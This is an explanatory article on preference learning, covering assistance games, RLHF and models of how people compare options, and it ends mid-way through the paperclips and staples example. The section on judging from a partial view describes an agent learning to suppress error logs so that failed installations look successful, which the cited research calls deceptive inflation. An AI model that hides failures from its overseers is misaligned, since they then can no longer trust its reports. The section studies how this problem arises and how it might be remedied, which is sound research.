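# The assumption that only the human knows the objective, in preference learning and assistance games

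## What it means to say that only the human knows the objective

In preference learning, a machine works out what a person wants from what she does or says, so that no programmer has to write the goal down beforehand. Most of this work assumes that there is an objective, that the person knows it, and that the machine doesn't. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this assumption its best-known mathematical form. One of its examples is a person who wants coffee, which a robot can learn by watching her behaviour, especially in the morning. The robot should learn that she wants coffee and help her get it, without coming to want coffee itself.

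A *reward function* assigns a number to each situation and action, with higher numbers for what the person prefers. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Ordinary planning starts from a reward function and looks for the policy that collects the most reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) takes a person's observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would serve well, assuming that the person is good at getting what she wants.

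In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described what a robot would do if it took IRL too literally. It watches someone get up, wash her face and fetch a coffee. It infers the reward function from her point of view, and the next day it washes its own face and tries to drink a coffee. She would rather find the coffee ready when she has finished washing.

That mistake is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the person's reward, whatever it turns out to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought another flaw was harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person performs the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently in front of a silent robot is a poor way to teach it about coffee. It would be better for her to explain the steps and show it where she keeps the backup supplies, and for the robot to ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Standard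 IRL can't represent these exchanges because only the person acts while the robot watches, so the researchers replaced it with a two-player game.

### The assistance game

They called the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. The usual name now is *assistance game*, strictly a wider family of which CIRL is the simplest case. In symbols the game is

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

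and each element has a plain meaning in the kitchen:

- $S$ is the set of world states: where the cups are, whether the pot is full.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the robot. The two sets can differ, since she can taste and it perhaps can't.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the transition rule. It gives the probability of each next state from the present state and both players' actions.
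- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. One member, θ, is hers.
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward, a single number that both players receive. Its form is common to all the possible people, and θ fills in what this one cares about.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the prior, the probability of each starting state and each θ before anyone has acted.
- $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, is the discount. With γ = 0.9, a coffee ten steps from now counts for about a third of a coffee now.

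Play begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ from $P_0$. Only the human sees θ. At each step, the human and robot see the current state, act, and see each other's action, and the transition rule produces the next state. The aim is to find a pair of policies that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards.

Because the reward is shared, the two players have no conflict of interest. Economists have long studied how an employer can get an employee to serve her ends, which is difficult because the employee has desires of his own. The robot in this game has none, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute misalignment in AI entirely to the gap in information. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a project that scales these games up, argues that the shared reward also gives the assistant no reason to deceive the person, because its score depends on the true reward and not on her feedback.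 This is true in the model, but in practice an engineer can't compute the true reward either and has to train the assistant on a stand-in.

Only the human knows the objective in the narrow sense that her behaviour can depend on θ directly, while the robot's can depend on it only through her. Her policy takes both the history of play and θ as inputs, but the robot's takes only the history. That history contains states and actions but no rewards. If the robot could see its reward after each move, it could find θ by trial and error.

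The human may know θ without being able to put it into words. Someone may pick the right cup by taste every time without knowing its ratio of milk to coffee. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) starts from much the same observation about experts, who can demonstrate a task without knowing how to program it. The requirement is still quite strong, because the human's policy must give an action for every situation the game can reach, including ones she has never met, and in the optimal pair of policies that action must be the right one given θ.

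If the human could state the objective θ in a form that the robot read without error, the game would be nearly over after her first move. A secret code would work as well, such as one tap on the counter for coffee and two for tea. The mathematics allows such a code because the optimal pair of policies is the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly before she saw θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program both players in this way. Real people have not agreed on a code with the robot, so it must guess how they act.

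Once her policy is fixed, the robot faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a problem of choosing one action after another while part of the state stays out of sight. Here the unseen part is θ. The robot keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible θ, which starts at the prior and moves with every action it sees her take:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto b_{\text{old}}(\theta) \cdot P(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

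The last factor is the *human model*, the robot's assumption about how her actions depend on θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which uses the same definition of the game a decade later, points out that the robot's update depends on her whole policy, not just the action she took. If she reaches for the coffee tin, what the robot should infer depends on whether she is making her own breakfast or showing the robot around.

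### How a choice becomes evidence

The most common human model is the *Boltzmann-rational* one, in which better options are more likely but not certain. If she chooses from a set of options $C$, the probability that she takes option $c$ is

$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r_\theta(c'))}$$

where $r_\theta(c)$ is the reward of the option under θ, and β says how reliably she picks what is good for her.

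Suppose that θ has two possible values, *coffee* and *tea*. Under each, the favoured drink is worth 1 and the other 0, and the robot initially considers both values equally likely. The human reaches for the coffee. If the robot assumes β = 1, it expects a coffee drinker to do this with probability 0.73 and a tea drinker with probability 0.27, so its belief in *coffee* rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If it assumes β = 5, the two probabilities are 0.993 and 0.007, and its belief rises to 0.993. The same action changes the robot's belief more in the second case because the robot assumes that the human chooses more carefully.

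A robot that assumes the wrong β can therefore become confident in the wrong answer. Suppose she is half asleep and her real β is 1, but the robot assumes 5. On about 27 per cent of mornings she will reach for the drink she likes less, and a robot that began such a morning thinking either drink equally likely to be her favourite will end it 99.3 per cent sure of the wrong one. The robot cannot infer β from her choices alone, because the formula contains only the product of β and the reward. A careless person with a strong preference and a careful person with a mild one behave identically if that product is the same.

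Psychologists and economists had used the Boltzmann formula for decades, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) adds a derivation that assumes only that a person's choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. As β grows without limit, each choice becomes a constraint that what she chose scores at least as high under θ as anything else she could have chosen. This constraint discards the strength of the preference, so someone who loves coffee and someone who only slightly prefers it would both choose it every morning.

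That paper's larger contribution is to show that many kinds of behaviour fit the one formula. Jeon and colleagues call a piece of feedback a *reward-rational choice* if we can specify the set of options the human was choosing from and a *grounding* that turns each option into something the robot could do, so that the reward function can score it. In a comparison, the set holds the two robot paths she was shown. In a demonstration, it holds every path she might have demonstrated. When she pushes a robot's arm off its course, the set holds all the pushes she could have given, and the grounding smoothly adjusts the rest of the robot's planned motion to fit the push.

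The choice of set affects what the robot can learn. In Jeon and colleagues' small grid world with a rug and a goal square, the robot learns from a comparison between a path over the rug and a path around it that the rug is bad to walk on. It learns nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. It does learn about the goal from a demonstration of the path around the rug, since the person could have gone somewhere else. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes the options a demonstrator had in mind, so the designer has to guess them, and a wrong guess spoils the inference. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the scheme, including β, to model demonstrations, comparisons and corrections.

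### The hidden-goal model and the missing reason to teach

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) presented a broadly similar model two years before CIRL. A user has a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find on her computer. An assistant sees the state and her actions but not the goal, and after each of her actions it updates its probabilities for the goal by the same rule as above. The user and the assistant share one objective.

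The *hidden-goal Markov decision process* takes the user's policy π as given, along with the states and the transition rule. Her policy depends only on the current state and her goal, so she is part of the environment, like the layout of the kitchen. Her actions may reveal a lot to the assistant, but she can't choose them *in order to* inform it, because her decision doesn't take into account the assistant's belief or the benefit of changing it. An assistance game instead solves for her policy and the robot's together. If a small loss now would teach the robot something that more than makes up for it later, the optimal pair of policies has her take the loss. The section on paperclips and staples works through an example.

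Removing the user's reason to teach also has advantages. Her policy π need not be optimal in any sense, so the model can include clumsy users and the many people who will never think about what their assistant is learning. Fern and colleagues also studied a restricted version in which the user accepts any offer that helps, and an unhelpful offer, such as a shortcut to the wrong folder, leaves her no worse off. They showed that if the assistant always makes the offer most likely to help, given the goals still possible, it makes at most $\log_2 n$ wrong offers for $n$ goals, because each rejection rules out at least half of the remaining probability. That is three wrong offers for eight folders and ten for 1,024. In their trials with human subjects in two game-like environments, the assistants cut the users' work substantially.

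### The assumptions behind the premise

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are primarily a tool for analysis, a way to write down assumptions and study their consequences, and that building present-day systems as solutions to such games would not by itself do much about the gravest risks. Lawrence Chan, who worked on a variant of CIRL as a student, is more critical in his retrospective, *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*. He thinks the formalism was never widely adopted and was too hard to apply to large models, and that the field settled on a cruder method with no human acting alongside the machine. Theoretical work continues, and at a 2026 machine learning conference Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues presented what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated games of this kind, in *Provably Optimal Learning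 Algorithms for Assistance Games*.

When used for analysis, the framework is informative only to the extent that its assumptions are explicit. It has seven assumptions, which can fail separately.

A *fixed objective* means that θ exists and stays the same throughout the game. *The Specification Trap* (2025) disputes that θ exists, using an argument from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: if some human values are incommensurable, with no common scale to weigh them on, then there is no "true utility function" for the robot to estimate. Circular preferences are a simpler problem. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of numbers to the options fits her preferences. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, list both nontransitive preferences like these and values that drift over time among the things current methods handle badly. The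 objection that θ may not exist is much stronger against a machine meant to learn "human values" than against one meant to learn how somebody takes her coffee. The assumption that θ stays the same is easier to relax than the assumption that it exists. Fern and colleagues let the goal change between episodes, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the person's private state vary from round to round.

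The assumption is that the person knows her objective, θ, when she acts and can tell which actions serve it. *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later* calls it "very weird" to assume this of real people, who often can't say whether they like durian until they have eaten some. A later section covers a person who doesn't know what she likes until she tries it.

*Coverage* means that the true θ is in Θ and has a prior probability above zero. The belief update multiplies each old probability by a factor based on the new evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Suppose the robot's Θ contains only *coffee* and *tea*, but the human likes plain hot water. Each morning the robot sees her boil a kettle and leave the coffee alone, and it grows more confident that she likes tea, so more data makes its error worse. Chan thinks that in practice the set of rewards almost certainly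 leaves out what the person prefers, and it's hard to see how a designer could check.

A *common prior* is one that both players know and that each can rely on the other knowing. The robot needs a prior to have any belief. The person needs to know the robot's prior in order to teach it, because otherwise she can't tell what it still has to learn. To follow its belief from step to step, she must also know which human model it uses. How much harm a wrong prior does depends on the stakes. In the restricted folder-finding model, Fern and colleagues show that the expected number of extra mistakes from a wrong goal distribution is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the assumed one, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This bound is often small, but it is infinite when the assumed distribution gives zero probability to a goal the user might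 have, which is the coverage problem again.

Under the *shared view* assumption, both players see the full state of the world and each other's actions. *NOPA* (2023), a project on household helpers, notes that full visibility of the world is a common assumption in work on assistance with unknown goals. But in a real kitchen, cupboards can hide objects. If the human walks past the coffee because she can't see it, a robot that sees it and assumes she does too will count this as evidence that she doesn't want coffee.

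*Correct human model.* The robot's $P(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ matches how she behaves. This is probably the most important of the seven, because without some human model the robot can infer nothing. As Chan's retrospective explains, any behaviour could come from rationally pursuing a preference, from a habit she would have whatever she wanted, or from a mixture of the two. According to *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), earlier work could allow for a person's biases if the designer knew them in advance; the paper's own assistant infers them together with the reward. In *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Dieckow and Murena show that an assistant that ignores biases and merely suggests the best action for the task can leave users worse off than no assistant at all. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a bad enough human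 model, a robot using their own method may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

The assumption describes a single human with a single θ. Osa and colleagues observe that many methods for learning from demonstrations assume one expert without saying so. If a coffee drinker and a tea drinker share a kitchen, a robot that takes them for one person will see that person reach for each tin about equally often. It will either learn nothing about either of them or conclude that the person chooses at random. Telling them apart solves only part of the problem, because the robot must still combine their preferences, and Jeon and colleagues regard how to do that ethically as an open problem. When the people want different things, the game also loses the shared reward that made it cooperative. Cai and colleagues note in their survey that people whose reports shape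 a common system may report strategically. For example, the tea drinker may exaggerate how much he dislikes the smell of coffee.

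## Learning an objective from a person's comparisons

People can often recognise what they want without being able to describe or demonstrate it. For example, nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a one-legged robot's body, but almost anyone can watch two short clips of the robot's attempts and say which came closer. When a machine learns from comparisons, a person says which of two pieces of behaviour is better, and the machine looks for a reward function that would explain her answers.

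Her answer is a choice between two options, so the Boltzmann formula from the previous section applies. With only two options it goes by the name of the *Bradley–Terry model*, after the statisticians who published it in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. If $R(A)$ is the learned reward added up over all the steps of clip A, the probability that she prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp R(A)}{\exp R(A) + \exp R(B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(R(A) - R(B)))}$$

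The rationality parameter β no longer appears because the learner can't separate it from the scale of the reward. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap in points between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee across the kitchen. In clip A it moves slowly and spills nothing, and in clip B it arrives sooner but spills some on the floor. Earlier comparisons favoured speed, so the learned reward currently totals 1 for A and 2 for B, and the formula gives a probability of 0.27 that the person will choose A. She chooses A. The *loss* for this answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave it, −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training changes the reward function to reduce the loss, here by raising A's total and lowering B's. If the totals become 2 and 1, the probability of her answer is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.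 Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same loss, because the formula depends only on the difference between them.

Surprising answers have the most influence. The pull on the gap between the two totals is one minus the probability of the answer she gave. It starts at 0.73 in this example, and would be only 0.05 for an answer to which the formula gave a probability of 95 per cent. The learner can't tell from her answer whether she preferred A because she hates spills or because she likes slow robots, and it needs her answers on other pairs to find out.

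### From backflips to language models

Earlier systems had learned from comparisons in small worlds, often with hand-picked features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to simulated robots and video games. The system uses one neural network as the agent's policy and another, the *reward model*, to turn what the agent observes and does at each step into a number.

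Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the predicted reward. The second takes pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person. She picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that she can't compare them, in which case the system discards the pair. The third keeps refitting the reward model to all the answers so far.

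Christiano and colleagues modified the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that any answer had a 10 per cent chance of being random. The original formula implies that people almost never err when one clip is far better than the other, but real people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate. To decide which pairs to show, the researchers trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They describe this method as a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

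On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 answers from a person performed nearly as well as when it trained on the task's true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, but with 5,500 answers the agent made substantial progress on most of them and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on a few. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent learned better from human answers than the comparable learning algorithm did from the game's score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, and people gave it credit for getting closer.

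The contractors who did most of the judging took three to five seconds per answer, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Their answers covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. Nobody had a reward function for the backflips. They took 900 answers, which the researchers gave in under an hour. But each result with real human feedback comes from a single run, and a member of the team did the judging on two of the eight robotics tasks. The figures therefore don't show how much the outcome depends on who is answering.

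The timing of the answers also mattered. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent found odd ways to score well on that part. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

This pipeline and its descendants are called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. For a language model, evaluators compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call the fine-tuning of large language models arguably the most impactful application of learning from preferences up to that time. Some later variants, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from the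 comparisons, but they still need a formula that links the person's choices to a reward.

### The person as a source of labels

RLHF starts from the same premise as an assistance game. Christiano and colleagues describe their system as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can act only by stating preferences. The unknown θ is the setting of the reward model's parameters that reproduces her reward, the Bradley–Terry formula is the human model, and her only actions are pressing one of a few buttons.

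The person is hardly a player in this version of the game. Her answers change nothing in the world where the agent acts, and the designers assume that she judges each pair on its merits instead of working out her best policy. They therefore treat her as *literal*, meaning that she acts as if nobody were learning from her, rather than *pedagogic*, meaning that she chooses her actions partly for what they teach. If she cares a great deal about spills, she can't volunteer an example or explain the principle. She has to wait until the system shows her two clips where one robot spills more than the other.

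Real evaluators don't always just report their preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed that a system would learn from them. Sometimes they overrode their own judgement to instil a norm that they thought the system ought to have. A learner that takes such answers literally will mistake them for the person's own preferences.

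### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

The formula in Christiano and colleagues' system also assumes that the person compares clips by their *partial return*, the sum of the rewards between the first frame and the last. Where the agent started and ended up affects the comparison only through the reward it collected on the way.

For example, a delivery van loses 1 point with every move until it reaches its destination, five squares away. In one clip it drives two squares towards the destination, and in the other it drives two squares away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each of them half the time, but almost everyone would choose the first.

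Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how far a path falls short of the best one available. For a world without chance events, they define the *regret* of a path σ as

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that anyone could still collect from state $s$ onwards. The van starts five squares out, so $V^*$ is −5. Driving towards the destination leaves it three squares out, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Driving away leaves it seven squares out, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model puts these numbers into the Bradley–Terry formula with the sign reversed, and it predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

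The two models can also predict opposite preferences. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, while a second car escapes the same wall with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second car's reward, so a person who followed partial return would prefer the car that is about to crash.

When luck is involved, the full definition of regret compares each action's expected result with that of the best action. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even if the ticket wins. Partial return would favour the winning ticket, so it models how people judge outcomes, while regret models how they judge decisions. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on how they are asked.

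To see which model describes people better, they recruited subjects online and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move lost the player 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick road. A coin added a point and a roadblock subtracted one. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, and hitting a sheep lost 50. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, they had 1,812 answers from 50 subjects. The average loss was 0.62 under the partial-return model and 0.57 under the regret model, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. This means the models gave people's answers a typical probability of roughly 54 and 57 per cent. The regret model describes people better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

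The difference was larger when the models were used to learn a reward. With small sets of answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With large sets, both models led to near-optimal driving, but only because the researchers had gathered a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model. Without that batch, the partial-return model produced a policy worse than driving at random.

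Partial return also has a problem that no amount of data can fix. Suppose the learner adds 2 points to the reward for every move, so each move earns 1 point instead of losing 1. The totals of any two clips of the same length rise by the same amount, so the predicted answers don't change. But a van that earns a point per move maximizes its total reward by never arriving. Knox and colleagues prove that if people answer according to regret, unlimited comparisons always determine a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by making all episodes the same length, though their stated reason was that the end of an episode can reveal the task.

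A related paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens when people answer according to regret but the learner assumes partial return. It then learns how much worse each move is than the best one, rather than the reward. In the van's case, it would learn 0 for a move towards the destination and −2 for a move away, where the true reward is −1 for both. An agent that follows those numbers on the same map still reaches the destination. If a road closes, an agent that follows the true reward will still take the best detour, but one that follows the learned numbers may drive into the barrier, because those numbers depend on the old map as well as the objective.

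Most RLHF for language models treats a whole answer as a single step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this largely removes the difference between the preference models, but they expect the difference to return as developers train language models on longer sequences of decisions.

These experiments also don't test the central premise of preference learning, that the person already knows the objective. The researchers needed to know each subject's reward function to check what the algorithm had learned, so they taught it to the subject beforehand, as prices in dollars. The studies test how a person turns a known objective into answers, and even this easier step doesn't follow the standard formula.

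### Training the person to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change the person's answers to fit whichever formula the algorithm already uses, rather than look for a better formula. They tried to change how she turns what she wants into a comparison, without changing what she wants. In effect, their approach asks her to learn the machine's conventions before she teaches it anything.

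They used the same kind of delivery game and compared three interventions with control groups. The first displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. This requires the true reward function, which nobody has in practice, so it served only as a proof of concept. The second trained people to calculate partial return or regret, with worked examples and feedback on practice answers. The third, which took the least effort, reworded the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", a second group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage partial return, and a third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage regret.

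They repeated two of the interventions under harder conditions. They trained some people on the delivery game, then asked them about a different game with a spaceship and new rewards. They also tried the rewording in a version of the delivery game where tunnels drop the van at a random exit. For this version they added a question meant to encourage another model, *change in expected return*, which scores a path by how much better or worse off it leaves the van, including the effects of luck.

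| Intervention | Target model | People (treated / control) | Did answers move towards the model? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Displaying the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
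| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Rewording, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Rewording, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

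Showing people the number and training them on the same game clearly changed their answers. The evidence for the rest is weaker. Most groups had about ten people, the statistical tests seem to count each answer separately even though one person gave as many as fifty, and the researchers judged the last column by looking at performance curves.

Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. People taught to follow partial return did so, but the algorithm learned a *worse* reward from their answers than from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the flaw that no amount of data can fix. If they are right, this is a serious warning about the whole approach, because a person can conform perfectly to the assumed model and still fail to communicate her objective. The researchers conclude that all the training interventions led to better-aligned rewards, without accounting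 for this case. In the spaceship game, the learned reward improved after regret training although people's answers hadn't measurably moved towards regret, which may just be noise.

Subjects trained to use regret reported more trouble concentrating in the spaceship game, and the researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game had tired them. The training may not have been worth the effort, because untrained people's answers in that game already fitted the regret model better than trained people's answers fitted partial return. It therefore seems easier to adopt the model that people already follow. But the regret model takes more computation, because the learner has to estimate the best possible future under each candidate reward function. A designer without enough computing power for this has a reason to train people to use partial return, at least in tasks where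 partial return can identify the reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately asking both kinds of question. Only answers about outcomes would show that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and only answers about decisions would show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

### Judging from a partial view

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator sees what happened. But someone who rates a chatbot's summary of a web page usually hasn't read the page, and someone who asks a software agent to set up her computer sees at most a log of its work. Both cases break the *shared view* assumption from the previous section. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out what RLHF does in such cases.

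In this model, the person still follows the Bradley–Terry formula, but she forms a belief about what happened from her observations and compares the rewards she expects under that belief. The standard algorithm ignores this step. Given unlimited answers, it learns how good each course of events *looks* to her, then trains the agent to produce whatever looks best to her.

In their main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. If the CUDA installation fails, an error normally appears in the log, but the agent can add an instruction that throws error messages away. With a penalty of 1 for hiding an error, the true rewards are:

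- 11 if both installations succeed;
- 1 if the agent installs the drivers and stops there;
- −4 if CUDA fails and the log shows it;
- −5 if CUDA fails and the agent hides it.

The person can't tell the second case from the fourth, because only the drivers appear in the log in both. If she considers the two equally likely, her expected reward is the average of 1 and −5, which is −2. Her reward for an openly reported failure is −4, so a hidden failure looks better to her than a reported one.

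If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an agent that hides its errors appears to earn an average of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, while one that reports them appears to earn 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors, although its true average is then only 3.0. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. The agent looks better than the truly best policy because the human overestimates the agent's reward by more, on average.

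A more suspicious evaluator would solve this problem. If she put the probability of a hidden error above five in six, she would rate a silent log below a reported failure, and RLHF would no longer favor hiding errors. But suspicion can also lead RLHF to choose a worse policy. Suppose CUDA now installs successfully only one time in ten, so the best policy is to install the drivers and stop, for a reward of 1. An evaluator who is 90 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure values this at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, and she values it correctly because the log shows her what happened. RLHF therefore picks the attempt with full logging. The agent gives up an average of 3.5 points of real reward to show that it isn't hiding a failure, which Lang and colleagues call *overjustification*. Compared with the best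 policy, the chosen policy reduces the average amount by which she underestimates the agent's reward, but it earns less. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that he worked hard, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always produce the same observations. They prove that a policy that RLHF ranks best but that isn't truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that RLHF doesn't rank best. Direct preference optimization has the same problem because it relies on the same answers. Lang and colleagues also cite experiments from 2024 as evidence that the danger isn't only theoretical. In these experiments, language models became deceptive after feedback from evaluators who had a partial view or too little time.

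If the learner knew what the evaluator believes after each possible log, it could try to correct for her partial view by looking for reward functions that explain her answers given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four cases where the ordinary method had failed, and it led to the best policy in three. The exception was the even-odds version of the CUDA example. After a successful installation, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the learner can't tell from her answers how she values the two cases separately. It can assign an implausibly high reward to succeeding with errors suppressed, balance it with a low reward for succeeding without suppressing them, and still fit every answer she gives.

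Outside a toy example, an evaluator couldn't write down her beliefs about every possible log, and Lang and colleagues expect that people form beliefs only about the few features that matter to them. To get around this, they say developers could pay for some evaluations with a full view and combine them with cheaper partial ones, or let the evaluator ask the agent what it did. Asking works only if the agent answers truthfully, which researchers don't yet know how to guarantee. The section on the off-switch game also discusses machines that know things the person doesn't.

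### Learning first or assisting throughout

In all of these systems, one part learns the reward and another part acts on it. Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, argue that this separation has a drawback. In their example, a robot has to bake a pie for a person, but it doesn't know whether she would like apple, blueberry or cherry, and she isn't there to ask.

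A robot that must learn the reward before it acts can either wait for the person to return or guess which pie she wants. A robot in an assistance game can instead make the dough, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling when she gets back. If the dough takes 30 minutes, filling and baking take another 40, and she returns after 30 minutes, waiting gives her the right pie after 100 minutes. Guessing gives her a pie after 70 minutes, with a one in three chance that it's the right one if all three fillings are equally likely. Starting on the dough gives her the right pie after 70 minutes.

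The dough-making robot has to plan before it knows her preference. It must expect to learn that preference later, identify which steps are worth taking whatever she says, and avoid using up ingredients it may need. It can also ask only questions whose answers affect what it does. If the only fruit left in the kitchen is cherries, it has no reason to ask how she ranks apples against blueberries. A separate reward-learning phase can't rule out such questions without information about what the robot will later be able to cook.

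In RLHF as Christiano and colleagues practised it, comparisons keep arriving while the agent trains, so the method isn't strictly two-phase. The endless rally in Pong shows why the comparisons should continue. But the agent still treats the current reward model as correct. It never acts in order to learn from the person's reaction, and it never delays an irreversible step until she has answered. A separate rule picks the clips, regardless of what the agent needs to know next. *AssistanceZero* makes a similar criticism of coding assistants that work like autocomplete, which predict what the user would type next when complementing her work might help her more.

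However, a system with separate phases for learning the reward and training the policy is much simpler to build. Deep reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than a person can watch. A reward model can provide the feedback at almost every step instead, and Christiano and colleagues estimate that this reduces the interaction required from the person by a factor of about a thousand. For one Atari game, they estimate a cost of about $36 for human labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 for computing. Both phases also use standard methods, since fitting the reward model is ordinary supervised learning and any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy.

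A robot that assists throughout can't divide the work like this. Its policy has to depend on everything the person has done so far, and the robot must weigh both the direct effect of each action and what that action might reveal. The theory of how to learn such policies is recent. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study repeated games in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. They measure success by *assistance regret*, the difference between what the pair earned and what the best pair of policies in hindsight would have earned.

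An assistance game also needs a more ambitious human model than RLHF does. In RLHF, the designer only has to model how a person chooses between two clips, and the studies of regret and of partial views show that even this is easy to get wrong. The pie robot has to interpret whatever the person does when she comes home. If she opens the fridge, she may be looking for the cherries or just for some milk.

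## Teaching by demonstration in the paperclips and staples game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-move game about office supplies to show when a person should accept a small loss to teach the robot.

The person moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The reward parameter θ lies between 0 and 1. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, whoever makes it. Only the person knows θ, and the robot starts by treating all values as equally likely.

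Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. In standard IRL, an expert does whatever earns the most on her own turn, which here means making two staples. The robot assumes she is an expert. The table shows where each choice leads, with (0, 2) meaning no paperclips and two staples.

| Her choice | Worth to her | What the robot concludes | What the robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
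| (0, 2) | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |
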